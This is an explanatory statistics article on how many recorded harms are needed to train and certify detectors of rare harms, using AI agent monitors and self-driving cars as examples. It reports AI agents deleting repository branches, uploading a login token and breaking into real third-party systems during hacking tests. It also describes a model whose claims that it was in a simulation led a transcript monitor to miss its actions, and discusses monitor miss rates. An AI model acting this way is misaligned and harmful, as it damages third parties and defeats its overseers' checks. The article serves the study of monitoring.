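# How many harms must occur before a learned harm detector becomes reliable

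## What a harm detector is and how its errors are counted

A learned harm detector is a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) trained or tuned on records of past incidents to flag or block future ones. Such detectors look for dangerous driving, adverse reactions to vaccines, misuse of chatbots and destructive commands from AI agents. Examples of common incidents, such as spam email, accumulate quickly, and each does little harm. When incidents are rare and serious, builders have few examples for training and testing, and each new example is another harm. Statistics can address how many harms must occur before a detector is reliable, but the answer depends a good deal on what "reliable" means.

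One example of a harm detector is the monitor that the AI company Anthropic built for Claude Code, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before doing either, and users approved 93% of the requests, often without paying much attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing the user's approval with that of a second language model, which reads the user's messages and Claude Code's proposed command and decides whether to let the command run. Low-risk actions such as reading files skip the check. For other actions, a fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first stage flagged and releases most of the false alarms.

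Anthropic built this monitor by writing instructions for an existing model and tuning it with examples of misbehaviour from internal use. The company's incident log records an agent deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to restructure a live database. A working monitor would have stopped every incident in the log. For testing, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions but only 52 real dangerous ones, because a dangerous action enters the test set only if the agent attempts it in a real session and someone captures and labels it. Having so few cases tempts builders to use the same ones for tuning and testing. Anthropic's engineers did this with the monitor's first stage, which tends to make the measured result look better than it should.

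### Harms, near misses and error rates

A *harm* is an event that has happened and that the detector is meant to catch. If the allegation in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is right, Claude Code caused one when it destroyed a developer's work. A *near miss* is an event that came measurably close to a harm, or a harmful action that someone or something stopped before it took effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one inside the company. The agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs), with deletions queued that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the monitor blocked the commands. The 52 test cases include both, because employees refused some of the actions and others came to light only afterwards.

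A detector's *miss rate* is the share of harms that it fails to flag, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of safe events that it flags. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4% for the complete monitor, counting the near misses in its test set as harms. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of harms and flagged 8.5% of safe actions, so adding the second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses.

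Neither figure reveals the *base rate*, the share of all events that are harms, because Anthropic collected the dangerous and the ordinary actions separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful. *Exposure* is the number of miles, hours, doses, queries or actions over which harms could have occurred. Over an exposure of a million actions, Anthropic's two rates would then give these counts:

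| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 4,083 | 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 2% of the alarms would be real, although the detector flags only one safe action in 250. Safe actions so outnumber harmful ones that even this small share of them produces most of the alarms. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case involving Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000, and the paper puts the test's false alarm rate at one in 14,000, so her chance of having the disorder was about 5%.

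### What a clean record shows

Safety claims often rest on a record with no failures. At most, such a record can support a *zero-failure bound*, which is the highest failure rate compatible, at a stated confidence level, with observing no failures.

The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of failure on each trial, and let the n trials be independent. One trial passes without failure with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

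(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. With 3,000 trials and no failures, it is 0.1%. The bound never reaches zero, however many trials pass without a failure. The approximation is close even for small samples. At 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%.

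Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or death. The ceilings on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

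The "failure" in the formula can be any error, as long as n is the number of times that error could have happened. *Parallax* (2026), which describes another screening system for agent actions, reports a false alarm rate of 0% because the system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The zero-failure bound for 50 trials is about 6%, roughly fifteen times the false alarm rate Anthropic measured on 10,000 actions.

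An upper bound on a harm's frequency is also a poor estimate of that frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug is on the market, which can make a reaction look more common than it is.

The 95% refers to samples. If the true failure rate were exactly 3/n, about 5% of samples of size n would still contain no failures, and at any higher rate fewer would. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses a stricter convention that allows only 2.5% of samples to contain no failures, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n. Samples without failures are common when n is small. Graves (2025) calculates that if a side effect affects 1% of patients, about 37% of 100-person studies will include no case of it. Bland calculates that such a study needs 229 people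 to have a 90% chance of including at least one case.

One AI experiment was accidentally too short to produce its rarest failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) made a model's tools fail at random at preset rates, with 50 trials in each batch. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch has a 95% chance of containing no failures. All 90 batches at the three lowest rates contained none, although failures were possible throughout.

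Calculating the probability that this particular system fails less often than 3/n requires a prior, meaning a distribution of belief about p before the trials began. The 95% alone does not give that probability. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, and a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally plausible, gives almost the same figure. But the older agent was known to cause reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that risk puts the 95% point at 0.11%, about sixteen times lower. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of exposure if the new agent resembles the old one.

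The 5% threshold is also a choice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the threshold from the consequences of a mistake. In its example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator should then ask for at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

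### When trials are dependent or conditions change

The derivation raises 1 − p to the power n, which is valid only if the trials are independent and p is the same in every trial.

Software often violates the first condition. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can lead an autonomous vehicle into a series of mistakes, and a first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next one more likely. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a safety claim too optimistic. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a record with none.

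Treating repeated attempts as independent can make the upper bound on the success rate much too low. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which attackers planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded while the monitor was on. If the attempts were independent, the success rate of such attacks would be below about 0.4%. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If runs of the same scenario nearly always have the same outcome, there are only about 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4%. The test also measured the agent and the monitor together. Without the monitor, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average, against the company's latest models, so any one of those models would have had roughly even odds of resisting 720 independent attempts on its own.

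The second condition, a constant p, is part of *stationarity*, the assumption that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. In a stricter configuration, *Parallax* applied a classifier trained on the text of malicious instructions to the agent's actions. The system then blocked 18 of the same 50 legitimate actions, 14 of them because of this mismatch between instructions and actions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no wrongly rejected actions in 1,000 simulated trials, but warns that real deployments will produce some because the simulation separated permitted from forbidden actions unusually cleanly. The rule of three would give a ceiling of 0.3% on the rate of wrongful rejections, but only for the simulation.

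A detector's miss rate also depends on the collection of harms it is tested on. By August 2026 Anthropic had found that its monitor missed 11% of dangerous commands planted in front of 1,053 paid testers, who themselves missed 86%, and 7% of synthetic attacks. The company cautions against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

The value of a clean record also depends on whether someone looked for failures, because the formula counts an unnoticed failure as a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of "zero events" how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

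### What "how many harms" can mean

At least five questions hide behind the phrase, and they have different answers.

One question is how many harms it takes to estimate how often harm occurs. The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the number of harms counted. If the harms are independent, a hundred of them determine the rate to within about 20% either way, while with ten the true rate could be anywhere from half the observed value to nearly double it. With no harms, the zero-failure bound gives only an upper limit on the rate.

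No formula can give the number of harms needed to train a detector without information about what the harms have in common. A *kind of harm* is a group of harms with a common mechanism, so that learning from one helps to detect the others. A classifier may learn a lot from ten harms of one kind but very little from ten of different kinds. The number also depends on what the classifier can already do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly recognised the dangerous command but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, so more examples of dangerous commands would do little to correct such errors.

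A detector's miss rate is the fraction of harms it fails to flag, so only harms count as trials when certifying it. Testing the detector on more safe actions doesn't help. By the rule of three, showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of harms takes about 300 independent harms, and the detector must flag all of them.

Raising a first alarm can take far fewer harms, because the count only has to be surprising. If a certain injury normally occurs once in ten years, the chance of two in a single year is about 1 in 200. Two cases give only a very rough estimate of the new rate, but they are reason enough to investigate.

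The hardest number to estimate is how many harms must occur before every kind has appeared. A standard method estimates the chance that the next harm will be of a new kind. If s of n recorded harms are the only ones of their kind, that chance is about s/n. For example, if ten of fifty recorded harms are one of a kind, the chance is about one in five. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this method to software bugs and describe s/n as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% against a true value of 7.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples.

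Nobody can fix the required number in advance, either. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about how failures are distributed, there is always some distribution with so many rare kinds that the chance of finding a new one stays close to 1. Its method therefore updates an upper bound on that chance as test results arrive, and testing can stop once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. This works for the inputs the testers draw from, but Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new types of failure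 that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures.

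## How many recorded harms a claim about misses needs

Suppose a monitor reads every interaction with some system and either flags it or lets it pass, and one interaction in a million is harmful. Working through this example shows how much the answers to "how many harms" can differ for a single detector.

### Testing a finished detector

To claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of harms, the builders need to test it on about 300 harms by the rule of three, or 299 by the exact formula. The detector has to flag every one, and the builders can't have used any of them to build or tune it.

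A test can also allow a few misses if it includes more harms. The last two columns of this table give the chance that a detector passes when its true miss rate is already better than the claim:

| Misses allowed | Harms needed | Chance of passing if it misses 0.5% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A detector that misses 0.5% of harms satisfies the claim but fails the 299-harm test more than three times in four. To expect to pass, builders need either a detector that misses far fewer harms than the claim allows or more harms to test it on. They also have to choose a row before they start. If they extend the test to 473 harms whenever the first 299 include one miss, a detector that misses 1% of harms passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

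The builders need 299 harms whether one interaction in a hundred is harmful or one in a million, because the calculation doesn't use the base rate. The base rate does affect how many interactions it takes to collect those harms. At one in a million, it takes about 299 million interactions on average, or about 328 million for a 95% chance of collecting enough. Someone also has to find the harms without relying on the detector. Otherwise the test leaves out harms that the detector misses and nobody else notices, and the measured miss rate comes out too low.

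Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use the same arithmetic to set a detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Their procedure trains the scoring on one part of the data, scores harms held out from training, and sets the threshold from the ranking of those scores. It needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) held-out harms, where α is the highest acceptable miss rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With both at 5% the minimum is 59, and with α at 1% it is 299. At the minimum, the threshold must be low enough to flag every held-out harm, so one harm with an unusually low score can cause many false alarms. With α still at 1%, 473 held-out harms are enough to ignore the lowest-scoring one.

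A more common practice is to pick a threshold that misses no more than the permitted share of harms in the sample. Tong and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 data sets and a 5% limit. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, because a threshold that only just meets the limit in the sample is about as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data to check the result, did no better.

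The minimum applies only to the held-out harms. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that the training examples affect how many false alarms the detector raises, but controlling its miss rate doesn't require any particular number of them. The procedure is still in use, and *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays.

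Tong and colleagues also tried their method on a record of the onsets of state-led mass killings over about 50 years. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded an onset. Their procedure holds out half of these rare cases, and even if a classifier catches all 30, the lowest ceiling on its miss rate that can be supported at 95% confidence is 9.5%. For the best of three classifiers, they suggest a ceiling of 20%, at 90% confidence, if analysts accept false alarms on up to 40% of the safe cases. Even 50 years of worldwide records did not support a strong claim, and the 20% ceiling also assumes that the cases are independent and that the causes of mass killing have stayed the same.

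### Training a detector

Testing evaluates one existing detector. Training also uses the recorded harms to choose a detector from many candidates, some of which will fit the record by luck.

Learning theory gives a number for this when the set of candidate rules is finite. For example, suppose the builders have a list of 100 warning signs. Each candidate rule selects some of the signs and flags any interaction that shows at least one selected sign, so there are 2^100 possible rules. Call this set of rules H and its size |H|, and suppose the builders adopt a rule that catches all n recorded harms.

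They want to avoid adopting a bad rule, meaning one that misses more than a share ε of all harms. A single bad rule catches n independent harms with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than exp(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them catches every recorded harm is no more than |H| × exp(−εn). Keeping this below δ requires

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

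For the monitor, ln|H| is about 69.3, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0 for a δ of 5%, and ε is 1%. These values give about 7,230 harms, which would take about 7.2 billion interactions to collect.

With only one candidate rule, ln|H| is zero and the formula gives 300, almost exactly the number needed for testing. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds about 69 harms. The same increase applies when builders use a test set to choose between versions of a detector. If they compare ten versions on the same harms and keep one that caught them all, they need about 530 harms to support the claim that 300 would support for a single version.

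The derivation counts only harms, so a rule that flags everything would pass because it misses nothing. In the example, the rule that selects all 100 warning signs catches every harm that any other rule catches, and harms alone give no basis for choosing a shorter list. Training therefore needs safe examples too. By the same derivation, about 72,300 safe interactions, none of them flagged, are enough to keep the false alarm rate below 0.1%. These are easy to collect because almost a million safe interactions occur for every harm.

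The calculation also assumes that some rule in the set catches every harm. If even the best rule misses a few, a more general bound based on Hoeffding's inequality replaces ε with 2ε². Determining every rule's miss rate to within one percentage point then takes about 360,000 harms, although sharper bounds reduce this when miss rates are low. Tong and colleagues had practical reason to avoid such bounds, because earlier classifiers based on VC theory, which extends the counting argument to infinite sets of rules, needed larger samples than many applications can supply.

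These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and a real detector may need far fewer. The derivation covers every possible distribution of harms and every way of choosing among the rules that fit, including always choosing the worst one. It also gives all 2^100 rules the same weight, though most of them are implausible. A model pretrained on large amounts of text starts with a lot of information about what a threat or a destructive command looks like, so it is much more likely to learn some rules than others.

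The bound can account for such preferences. Before looking at any harms, the builders give each rule a weight, with the weights totaling at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the rule they choose. If pretraining justified a weight of one in a thousand for that rule, about 990 harms would be enough instead of 7,230. Some detectors of chatbot misuse adapt after a single observed attack, so learning can take far fewer harms than the worst-case number. But even a detector that has learned everything it needs from one harm must catch all of 299 new ones before anyone can claim, at 95% confidence and on test results alone, that it misses fewer than 1%.

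### Ten events per predictor

Medical researchers often use a much simpler training guideline, which requires at least ten events for each predictor. It applies to logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. Under this rule, a logistic regression on the monitor's 100 warning signs would need 1,000 harms, about a seventh of the worst-case number.

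The word "events" refers to cases of the rarer outcome. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines the ratio as the size of the smaller outcome group divided by the number of parameters that the model estimates, so a predictor with several categories can count more than once. Researchers sometimes count participants instead of events. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per predictor and had 115 patients to analyse, but only 18 of them had the muscle loss being studied. The model had six predictors, which left about three events for each, and the paper presents it as exploratory. Counting interactions instead of events would be a much larger mistake for the constructed monitor, because a million recorded interactions contain about one event.

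The evidence for requiring ten events per predictor is weak. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016), van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues compared three earlier simulation studies with conflicting conclusions. One supported the rule, another found severe problems mainly at two to four events per predictor, and the third found substantial problems even above ten. To explain the disagreement, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 465 scenarios, with 10,000 data sets in each. The error in the estimated weights depended on the total sample size and the strength of the predictors as well as on the number of events.

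Part of the disagreement came from *separation*, which happens when some combination of predictors perfectly divides the events from the non-events in the sample. The usual fitting method then fails to give a usable estimate. Earlier researchers had used different methods to detect and discard such samples, and van Smeden and colleagues found that the choice of method could change the results substantially. With a handful of harms and a long list of predictors, some combination will often divide the sample perfectly by chance, which someone building a harm detector could mistake for success.

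The fitting method also matters. At six to ten events per predictor, ordinary estimates exaggerated the simulated associations by 8.4% on average. Firth's correction, a penalty that pulls extreme estimates towards zero, reduced the exaggeration to 0.4% on the same data. A fixed ratio of events to predictors cannot account for this difference. The guideline also has a more modest purpose than the learning-theory bound. It limits bias and instability in a model's weights, but a model with perfectly stable weights can still miss a third of all harms.

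### False alarms at a low base rate

Harms are a hundred times rarer here than in the earlier Claude Code illustration, so false alarms outnumber true ones by even more. Suppose the monitor flags 0.1% of safe interactions, which would be a low false alarm rate in most settings. There are 999,999 safe interactions for every harm, so the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms per harm. If one interaction in a thousand were harmful, it would raise about one false alarm per harm.

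Reducing false alarms to one per harm would take a false alarm rate of one in a million. By the rule of three, about 3 million safe interactions without a false alarm would be enough to support a claim that the detector achieves this rate, and only about three harms occur in that time. Supporting the claim about misses takes a hundred times as many interactions.

Such a rate is much harder to achieve than to verify. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but lets more harms through. A person or a slower model can instead check whatever the detector flags. If there are 1,000 alarms per harm and a person spends one minute on each, the checking takes about 17 hours per harm, and almost every alarm is false. The second check also adds misses, as it does in Claude Code's monitor. If the detector misses 1% of harms and the second check wrongly clears 1% of those that reach it, the system misses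 about 2%. A claim about the system's miss rate therefore requires testing the whole chain, including the reviewers.

Human reviewers can mistake real problems for false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. A person had to judge each flagged environment. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

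### Kinds of harm that nobody has recorded

If the 299 test harms are a random sample of the harms to come, they include new kinds of harm in the right proportion, and the claim about misses covers those kinds too. But if builders have only a training record, their detector may do well on every kind of harm in that record and badly on other kinds.

Suppose the monitor's record contains 50 harms, 12 of which are the only ones of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied to software bugs, gives a 12/50, or 24%, chance that the next harm will be of a new kind. This works because if we remove one of the 50 harms at random and treat it as the next to arrive, the chance that the remaining 49 include nothing of its kind is 12 in 50. A detector that catches every recorded kind of harm and no others would therefore miss about a quarter of future harms.

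I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised the estimate while working to break the German Enigma cipher during World War II, according to a talk by Alon Orlitsky, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, reported in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). Orlitsky and his students applied it to more than 50,000 terrorist incidents in some 12,000 cities, using each year's incidents to predict the next year's in cities that had seen few or none. Orlitsky said the predictions tracked the actual numbers well.

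How far off might the 24% be? On average the estimate is slightly too high, by no more than 1/n, which is 2 percentage points for 50 harms. The error in any one sample can be a good deal larger. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large samples the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.62/n. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 11 points for 50 harms. They also give an approximation that depends on the record itself:

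mean squared error ≈ (1/n) × [2b/n + (a/n)(1 − a/n)],

where a is the number of kinds seen once and b the number seen twice. With 12 kinds seen once and, say, five seen twice, the typical error is about 9 points. The unseen share could then easily be 15% or 33%.

A better formula would help only a little. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no estimator can have a worst-case squared error below about 0.25/n, or an error of about 7 percentage points for 50 harms. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) calculates the worst case for Good-Turing more exactly when the number of possible kinds of harm is known, but builders of harm detectors rarely know that number.

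Guarantees that hold with high probability for every possible distribution are much weaker. An early one, which Rajaraman and colleagues quote, limits the error at 95% confidence to about 690 percentage points when n is 50. This limit is useless because a share can't exceed 100%. It drops below 10 points only after about 1.1 million harms. Some of the uncertainty comes from the unseen share itself, which varies from one sample to the next. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a theorem that the chance of this share exceeding its average by x or more is at most exp(−x²n). For 50 harms, this still allows an excess of 24 points one time in twenty.

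These errors are in percentage points, so they are least informative when the unseen share is small. If every kind in the record had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero. That might be within a point of the truth, but it would not help a builder who needs to know whether the share is 1% or 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator is guaranteed to have a small error relative to the true share, even as the sample grows without limit.

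The estimate also depends on how analysts sort the recorded harms into kinds. The estimated unseen share is 100% if every harm counts as its own kind and zero if all harms count as one kind. At the National Academies workshop, the statistician David Aldous objected that methods like Orlitsky's ignore structure in the data, such as what the attacked cities have in common. Another participant pointed out that the systems keep changing, so analysts must keep repeating the calculation. Orlitsky added that the methods can fail where there is competition. This is a serious limitation for a detector of deliberate misuse, because attackers who learn which kinds of harm it catches will switch to others.

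### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find secret information in a simulated network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application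 before concluding that the target was real and stopping. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried and failed to abandon the task, and then broken into a third party's machine.

If a detector catches all four, it could still miss up to 53% of such events at 95% confidence, the result of solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05 for the miss rate p. Counting the seven runs separately would lower this upper bound to 35%, but four of those runs repeated the same test and attacked the same company, so they are hardly independent.

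Even the 53% ceiling on the miss rate is optimistic, because the incidents share a cause. One outside partner built all four tests, and all four had the internet connection open by mistake. If a detector that catches one incident is almost certain to catch the others, the four amount to a single trial. One success in one trial only supports a ceiling of 95%.

Anthropic ran several existing monitors on the first three incidents. The classifiers that guard its public models against hacking requests would have blocked all three, but by the same arithmetic their miss rate could still be as high as 63%. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three, so its miss rate could be as high as 86%. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the monitor is instructed to permit hacking exercises.

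The hacking classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They triggered on the opening instructions, probably because those describe an offensive exercise, and they flagged many actions that came before the model reached the internet. They would presumably have stopped a harmless run of the same test too. In these tests they behave almost like the rule that flags everything. Anthropic leaves both them and the auto-mode monitor out of hacking tests because they raise so many false alarms, which is why neither was running when the harms occurred.

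Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents. But Anthropic built it in response to those incidents, so they are not evidence of how often it would miss new harms.

Finding the incidents was itself a detection problem with a very low base rate. The first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six were harmful, or about one in 23,500. That review missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many types. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The base rate in the larger collection is about one harmful run in 69 million, but it is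 that low mostly because Anthropic included so many transcripts with little chance of such a harm. The initial scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for every harmful run.

Such a search can find no misses because the reviewer missed them too. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which uses Claude to read transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

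The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind depends on how these four are sorted. It is zero if they are sorted by the open connection, since they are then all one kind, but could be as high as 100% if they are sorted by what the model did, since they might then be four kinds. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, shows why zero is too low. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet there too, but the institute had given it internet access on purpose. A detector that had learned from Anthropic's four incidents to look for a connection left open by mistake would have missed this incident.

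## Self-driving cars: what miles without a death can show

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A company could drive a self-driving car for tens of millions of miles without a death and still know little about whether it is safer than a human driver. Driving is a useful case for asking how many harms it takes to establish a rate, because miles driven are easy to measure and milder harms are common enough to count.

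### The 2016 calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, when Google's 55 test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The table gives the miles they found necessary at 95% confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets:

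| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no harm occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the zero-failure bound, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

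Any large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, and the precision of its measured rate then depends on how many deaths there are. A count of x independent harms varies by roughly the square root of x, so at 95% confidence the relative error is about 1.96/√x. Setting this to 20% gives

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur in 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take 400 years to drive. Every column in the second row requires 96 harms. Reaching 96 injuries takes fewer miles only because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

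Proving an improvement is harder still when the improvement is small. If h is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate, the required mileage is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a car that is safer an 80% chance of passing. For a car that is 20% safer, the formula gives 11 billion miles, in which about 99 people would die. For a car that is 5% safer, it gives 215 billion miles. Without the 0.842, the car that is 20% safer would need 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, but it would pass only half the time.

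Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculation treats the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. They conclude that test driving alone cannot establish a car's safety before its release, and recommend simulation, pilot schemes and regulation that changes as evidence arrives.

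Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, objected to the imaginary fleet in a mailing-list exchange and called the 400-year figure "just silly". He said that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what could justify allowing such cars on the road in large numbers, and a fleet of 100,000 would already be there. A larger fleet does shorten the wait, as Jones says, but it does not reduce the number of deaths needed to measure the death rate.

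### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo carries passengers without a human driver in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March 2026 in the five areas its safety analysis covers. By the end of June, the total in Waymo's online safety data was 271.3 million.

Suppose nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles, and the chance of seeing none is about 9%. The record would therefore support the claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers with only 91% confidence. Over 271.3 million miles, the confidence would be 94.8%. Reaching 95% takes about 275 million miles, which the fleet would have passed early in July at more than 4 million miles a week.

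That clean record is hypothetical, because the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car happened in January 2025, according to the *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those causing serious injury and publishes no separate total. With exactly one death in 271.3 million miles, the confidence would be 79%. Reaching 95% would take about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw statistically significant conclusions about fatal crashes.

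It has driven enough to draw them about less severe ones. Waymo's figures to June 2026 compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The last column follows from the reductions that the company reports:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 180 |
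| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

About 180 injury crashes are enough to estimate the injury-crash rate to within 15% either way, which is more precise than Kalra and Paddock asked for. Three serious crashes give a very imprecise estimate of the serious-crash rate, because the true average for that mileage could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. But human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and even 8.8 is 85% fewer. A few harms can therefore show a large improvement without giving a precise rate.

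Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles, and the company estimates human drivers would have had about 1.2. Drivers with the human rate would also have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

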